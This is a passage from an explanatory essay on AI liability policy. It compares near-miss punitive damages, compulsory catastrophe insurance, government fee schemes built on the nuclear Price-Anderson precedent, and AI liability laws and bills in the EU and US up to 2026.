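In Weil's scheme, a jury would hear experts and choose the probability, *N*, from within a reasonable range. *N* is what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had, or should have had, when it trained or released the system. For catastrophic AI risk, that range is very wide. In the study of disagreement described earlier, the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics', and awards based on the two estimates would differ by the same factor.

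The developer's beliefs still matter, because the threat can influence it only to the extent that it expects a near miss. If courts would add $9 billion after a near miss, a developer that puts the yearly chance of one at 0.1% expects to pay $9 million a year, while an insurer that puts it at 2% would expect $180 million. Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if the people in charge expected warning shots to be rare.

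*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) also objects that punitive damages on this scale would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find, that courts would make erratic estimates, and that a developer might consider good lawyers a less risky investment than safety research.

Weil does not now rely on damages alone, and may never have. Weil and colleagues also recommended strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and possibly lighter rules for technology that proves safer than what it replaces, such as self-driving cars. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) was a reply to three writers who thought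 liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

### What a required limit does

An insurance mandate can change a developer's precautions without an increase in the damages courts award. Suppose a law requires the developer to buy $1 billion of cover from an outside insurer. The insurer charges $26 million, or $13 million if the developer uses the safety measure. The measure costs $6 million, so the developer adopts it and pays $19 million in all, even if it still believes that the measure prevents only $2 million of losses.

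Under an insurance mandate, the regulator decides how large a loss the developer must take seriously, and the insurer judges how likely that loss is.

For losses above the required limit, the developer again relies on its own estimate. With a limit of $100 million, the measure would earn a discount of $1.3 million, and the developer would expect it to save another $1.8 million on the uninsured part of the loss. The total, $3.1 million, is less than the measure's $6 million cost. The developer would adopt the measure only if the limit were at least about $364 million, ignoring anything extra it would pay to avoid risk.

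A mandate costs taxpayers little, unlike the subsidies that persuaded farmers to insure their crops, but it can also stop a product altogether. A model that would earn $15 million a year isn't worth releasing if cover and the measure together cost $19 million. If the insurer is right about the risk, stopping the release is a good outcome, because the model would cause $20 million of expected harm without the measure. If the developer is right, the expected harm without the measure is only $5 million, and the public loses a useful product.

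### Does overconfidence strengthen the case for compulsion?

*Overconfidence, Insurance and Paternalism* (Sandroni and Squintani, 2007) shows that overconfidence can weaken the case for compulsory insurance, even though overconfident people buy too little insurance. The paper starts from Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, in which insurers limit the cover they sell to safe customers so that risky ones won't pretend to be safe. In that model, compulsory cover at an average price can benefit everyone, provided that few customers are risky. Risky customers pay less, while safe customers pay more for the compulsory part but can buy more cover because insurers can relax the limit.

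Sandroni and Squintani add customers who are risky but believe they are safe. They choose the same policies as safe customers, so insurers cannot separate the two groups. The price of those policies rises to reflect the average risk, and if enough buyers are overconfident, customers who know they are risky no longer want them. Insurers then don't need to limit cover, and compulsory insurance no longer benefits safe customers but only makes them subsidise risky ones.

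For example, suppose 100 developers are each worth $2 billion and face a possible $1 billion loss. Forty have a 1% risk and know it, thirty have a 3% risk and know it, and thirty have a 3% risk but believe it is 1%. Leaving out the loading, cover for the seventy who believe their risk is 1% costs 1.86 cents per dollar. With the same attitude to risk as in the earlier examples, a developer whose risk really is 1% would buy only about $68 million of cover. If the law made everyone buy full cover at the average price of 2.2 cents, that developer would pay $22 million and be worse off by the equivalent of about $8 million.

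Spinnewijn reaches the opposite conclusion because the model makes a different assumption about which customers disagree. In Sandroni and Squintani's model, customers with different true risks have the same beliefs, whereas in Spinnewijn's, customers who would face the same risk if they took the same care have different beliefs. Insurers can then tell optimists from pessimists by the policies they choose, and may reduce the cover in the optimists' policy to deter pessimists from choosing it. Optimists see little harm in the reduced cover, but the harm is large because their risk is higher than they think. A mandate can restore the missing cover.

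Both assumptions probably hold for AI. Developers differ in their safeguards and in their views of their own risk, and companies that are similar in one can differ greatly in the other. Testing would make a mandate fairer, because a safe developer whose premium reflected its test results would not subsidise a careless one. Sandroni and Squintani also find that training that corrects overconfidence can help safe customers without hurting those who already know they are risky.

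A more basic reason not to apply their result directly to AI developers is that their model covers losses to the insured. A footnote excludes liability insurance, which covers harm to others. Mandatory insurance can benefit the people a developer harms even if it is unfair to the safest developers.

### A mandate for catastrophes

Trout compares two designs for an AI insurance mandate. The first would apply to many developers and businesses, cover many kinds of harm up to about $100 million, and allow exclusions and captives. Trout expects it to achieve little because insurers would exclude catastrophes, compete to cover everyday risks, and wait to see what claims came in, while the largest companies would insure themselves through captives.

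Trout prefers a mandate that would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks, which could include critical infrastructure failures, attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and large-scale harm from AI agents. The required coverage limit would be at least $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude the named risks and would need a strong financial-strength rating. A captive that insures only its owner would not qualify.

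The ban on captives matters most for an optimistic developer. A captive can use its parent's estimate of the risk, so a mandate that allowed captives would make the developer set some money aside but leave that estimate unchallenged.

Trout doubts that the market would supply the cover on its own. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that limits well above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. With a 30% loading, a price of 6% corresponds to a 4.6% yearly chance of a total loss, nine times the developer's estimate in the examples, although much of the price would pay for capital and uncertainty rather than expected losses.

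Governments would therefore have to help create an insurer. Trout suggests that they encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover developers through a *joint underwriting association*, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. Trout prefers the mutual because it should charge less and invest more in safety. But the pool's estimate of the risk would come from outsiders, which is an advantage if the aim is to correct developers' optimism. Trout gives this advantage less weight.

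Critics doubt that any insurer could price such risks. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle just as much, that a mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and that an insurer can require particular safeguards even when it can't calculate a discount for them. Requiring safeguards helps only if someone already knows which ones work.

Compulsory insurance could also create a lobby against liability, because insurers pay less when courts award less. Trout points out that plaintiffs' lawyers lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study found insurers had surprisingly little influence on the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. A single insurer covering the whole industry might still resist better safety standards under a negligence rule, because courts often judge care by industry practice, and keeping that standard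 low could reduce claims. Trout therefore thinks a mandate works best with strict liability.

The hardest limit to overcome is how much insurers can cover. A $2 billion policy would pay for 2% of a $100 billion disaster, and how the developer handled the rest would depend on its own beliefs. If no insurer, mutual or pool offered the required coverage, the mandate would stop frontier development. Even Trout, whose employer could gain from a mandate, calls that outcome a pyrrhic victory.

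### Nuclear power and the government as insurer

Nuclear power is the main precedent for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of large American reactors buy as much liability insurance as the market would sell, which was then $60 million. The government promised another $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that clear liability and compulsory insurance can direct money towards modelling risks and designing safer systems, and so make later regulation easier.

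Nuclear operators now carry $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Because operators pay into this second layer only after an accident, no one has to agree beforehand on how likely an accident is. The first layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist insurer with a monopoly on this cover. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

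The second layer would be hard to copy for AI because there are too few leading developers. The United States has more than 90 reactors to share the cost of an accident. Five AI developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to raise a similar sum, and some start-ups might be unable to pay after an accident.

In the early scheme, the government set its fee with little regard to risk. It charged $30 a year for each megawatt of a reactor's heat output, so the operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor would have paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of protection. Trout observes that such a fee gave operators a reason to limit the size of a plant but not to take any other precaution.

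Trout proposes a compulsory government insurance scheme for AI. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each large training run, and the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't. Trout prefers this to government reinsurance, which would leave private insurers between the government and the developer. The American terrorism backstop charges insurers nothing in advance, so it gives them no price for the risk.

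A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would determine the fee. To encourage honest answers, the government would use a method called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to put a risk above 1% and 30% do, those 30% receive a bonus. A developer still gains from a low fee, so Trout suggests excluding a developer's answers from the calculation of its own fee and making sure that most respondents are independent.

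Trout would return the fees to developers as matching funds for safety research. Under the proposed formula, a project would receive $16 million in total if four developers each gave it $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gave $4 million alone. Broad support would show which research the industry found useful.

This scheme most directly settles whose probability to use, because it pools everyone's. However, if the experts all rely on the same mistaken argument, the pooled figure and the fee will be wrong even if they answer honestly. The scheme also can't insure against extinction, because no government would be left to pay, though the fee could discourage developers from risking it.

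### Laws and bills by December 2026

The European Union has moved towards strict liability without compulsory insurance. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so the public's expectations matter more than the manufacturer's, much as in Franzoni's version of negligence. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Businesses can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. The European Commission dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025.

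American states have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the loss in the examples here. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law requires liability insurance. Another California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

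Bills in Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over AI systems under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers disclose how the systems work.

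OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different sides on state AI bills. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, a less strict bill. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

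Under a rule like the one in Illinois, a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing for the $1 billion harm. The $6 million measure would therefore save it no damages, whether it believed the risk was 0.5% or 20%. An insurer would have no claims to prevent, so it would have no reason to offer a discount.
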